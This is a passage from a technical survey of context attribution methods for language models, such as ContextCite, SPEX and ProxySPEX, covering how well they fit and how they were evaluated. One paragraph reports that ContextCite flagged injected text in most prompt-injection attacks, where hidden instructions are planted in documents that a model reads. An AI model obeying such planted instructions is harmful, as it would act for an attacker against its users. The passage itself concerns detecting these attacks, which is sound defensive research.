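The ranking is now right, but the linear model still fits poorly. It predicts log-odds of 7 for the full prompt instead of 5, and explains only 67% of the variance across the combinations.

More repetition can also distort the ranking. If five sentences state the year, each one matters only when the other four are missing, which happens in 1 of 16 combinations. Each then gets a coefficient of 0.5, which is lower than C's, whereas its Shapley value would be 1.6. On average, only one in 32 random deletions would remove all five. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the method to have trouble with repeated information, and suggest leaving a few deletions out of the regression and testing its predictions on them.

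### Tests against gradients and later methods

The 2024 evaluation used two measures. One was the drop in the answer's log-probability after deleting the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. The other, the linear datamodeling score, was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random deletions. The main tests used two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets.

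With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative. One was a gradient score, which adds up the absolute gradients of the answer's log-probability with respect to the numbers that represent each token. Multiplying the gradients by those numbers worked less well. Attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others, came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. In a smaller test, ContextCite also beat the alternatives on Llama-3-70B.

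Both measures delete passages, which favours methods that learn from deletions. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) make this criticism in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, which compares ContextCite with three successors. AttriBoT approximates the results of deleting each passage in turn, with less computation. TracLLM combines such deletions with a search through long texts. TokenShapley combines Shapley-style values with comparisons of the network's internal representations. The table gives their linear datamodeling scores on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents.

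| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| AttriBoT | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| TracLLM | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| TokenShapley | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Trinh and colleagues measured whether the model still answered multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity correctly, each with six passages. TracLLM usually did best by this measure. On Qwen3 32B, its top three passages alone recovered all the accuracy that the full text had added. Deleting those three lost only 44% of that gain, which suggests that the other passages contained some of the same information. ContextCite's top three recovered 78% of the gain, and deleting them lost 19%.

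Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, choose deletions adaptively, using the results so far to decide which passages to test next. They report up to 30% fewer model runs than existing methods, with equal or better scores.

ContextCite can also help detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model will read. It gave the injected text the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 attacks generated by an optimisation algorithm. In one failure, the attack changed the answer only slightly.

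### Interactions between passages

The regression fits the bridge example poorly because it has no term for A and B together. Let a be 1 if A is present and −1 if it is missing, and define b and c in the same way. The log-odds are then exactly

2.5 + 2a + 2b + 0.5c − 2ab

The term −2ab shows that A and B are partly redundant. A positive coefficient would mean that two passages contribute more together than separately, for example when each contains half of the answer. This way of writing a function is a Fourier transform, with one coefficient for every subset of passages.

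A hundred passages have too many subsets to estimate every coefficient. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that nearly all the coefficients are close to zero. It chooses which passages to hide using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, and decodes the model's outputs to find the large coefficients. It can handle about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier methods that search for interactions. It can fail if many coefficients are large.

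For one HotpotQA question with 128 sentences, the most important three-way interaction that SPEX found was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions how much such agreement establishes, because the annotations list the necessary sentences without showing how they combine.

Kang and colleagues also changed the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini answered a true-or-false question about this version incorrectly 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found that the two mentions of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. This is consistent with the model responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

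SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs fewer because when three passages have a large joint effect, pairs of them usually do too, and boosted decision trees are good at learning such patterns. ProxySPEX hides passages at random, trains the trees to predict the language model's output, and calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to describe the trees' predictions in two of the tasks.

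| Method | Runs for 100 passages | Finds interactions |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | No |
| ProxySPEX | about 1,300 to 5,300 | Yes |
| SPEX | about 20,000 | Yes |

Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the runs. Across four datasets, it predicted the effects of hiding inputs about 15% to 25% better than a LASSO without interactions, and the LASSO stopped improving as runs were added. That LASSO is close to ContextCite, except that the experiment replaced hidden passages with placeholders instead of deleting them. The HotpotQA test used 50 questions and either Llama-3.1-8B, according to the main text, or Llama-3.2-3B, according to the appendix. In simulations, ProxySPEX's trees did worse when interactions among many inputs occurred without interactions among fewer of those inputs.

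### Misleading prompts

Deleting text avoids one kind of extrapolation, because language models have trained on texts of many lengths and a short prompt is not unusual in itself. Replacing each missing sentence with a placeholder may produce a less familiar input, as marking columns as missing seems to have done for TabPFN.

But deleting a random half of an article's sentences still leaves an odd text and can change its meaning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give this example: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Suppose the question is whether John visits San Francisco, and the model's original answer is that the text doesn't say. Deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John, so that answer becomes wrong and the deleted sentence gets a high score, although it contains no information about John.

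Using larger passages should reduce this problem, because a paragraph depends less on its neighbours than a sentence does. Single words depend on their neighbours more than sentences do. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found lower linear datamodeling scores for individual words than for sentences, and they suggest these dependencies as one possible reason.

### Fine-tuning on masked text

Another solution is to include texts with missing words in the model's training. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) did this in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* with RoBERTa, a model that learned language by filling in hidden words. RoBERTa usually needs fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples, before it can classify texts. During fine-tuning, they left half of the examples in each batch intact. In the other half, they replaced anywhere from 0% to 100% of each example's tokens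 with a mask symbol.

Masked fine-tuning did not lower accuracy on complete texts for any of 16 classification datasets, although it took up to about twice as many passes through the data. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model did worse on fully masked texts than it would have by always guessing the most common class. Masked fine-tuning corrected this, and a statistical test of the network's internal activations then showed almost no sign that partly masked texts were unfamiliar to it.

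Madsen and colleagues could then run a deletion test without having to retrain the network at every step, which ROAR requires. They masked the highest-scoring tokens in stages, recomputed the scores after each stage, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from masking random tokens. The table gives the area between the two accuracy curves (in per cent, higher is better) for film reviews (SST2) and artificial reasoning questions (bAbI-2).

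| Scores | SST2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Masking one token at a time | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Search for the most damaging order | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Masking had a large advantage over integrated gradients on the film reviews but none on the reasoning questions. The advantage also depended on the signs of the scores. When Madsen and colleagues ranked tokens by absolute score, the results on the reviews fell to 16.6 for masking and 13.7 for integrated gradients. The search in the last row directly optimises the quantity that the test measures, so its high score is expected.

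Madsen and colleagues couldn't use this test to measure how much masked fine-tuning improved the scores, because the test isn't valid when masked inputs are out of distribution for the model. The scores also explain only the model fine-tuned with masking, so they are relevant only if a developer deploys that model. Madsen and colleagues expect masking to be harder to add to models that generate text from left to right, such as Llama, and leave this to future work.

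### Knowledge from the prompt and from training

A passage can support an answer and still score zero if the model learned the same fact in training. Trinh and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on cybersecurity documents, then prompting them with passages from those documents mixed with passages the models had not seen. After fine-tuning, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted downwards.

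Fine-tuning changed the rankings too. Rankings from before and after it scored between 0.34 and 0.56 on a measure of overlap that emphasises the top ranks, where 1 means identical. Two random rankings of six passages would average about 0.31. Random variation in the methods, or other effects of fine-tuning, may have caused some of the disagreement. The scores were also almost useless for telling which passages the model had already seen, as the best method was right 52% of the time and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

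Trinh and colleagues regard the low scores as a failure. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider them unintuitive but consistent with what ContextCite measures, which is whether a passage caused the answer, not whether it supports the answer. That measure suits someone investigating whether a suspicious document changed the answer, but someone checking the answer against the evidence needs to find every passage that supports it, including those the model didn't need.

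A low score for every passage suggests that the answer came from the model's weights, but doesn't identify the training documents responsible. Deleting a passage from the prompt leaves the weights unchanged. To measure a training document's importance by deletion, an analyst would have to retrain the model without it.

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to this problem for a small image classifier. They used results from 300,000 networks that other researchers had trained, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The interactions they found included groups of very similar images whose joint effect on a prediction was smaller than the sum of their separate effects, as with the two sentences that give the year the bridge opened.
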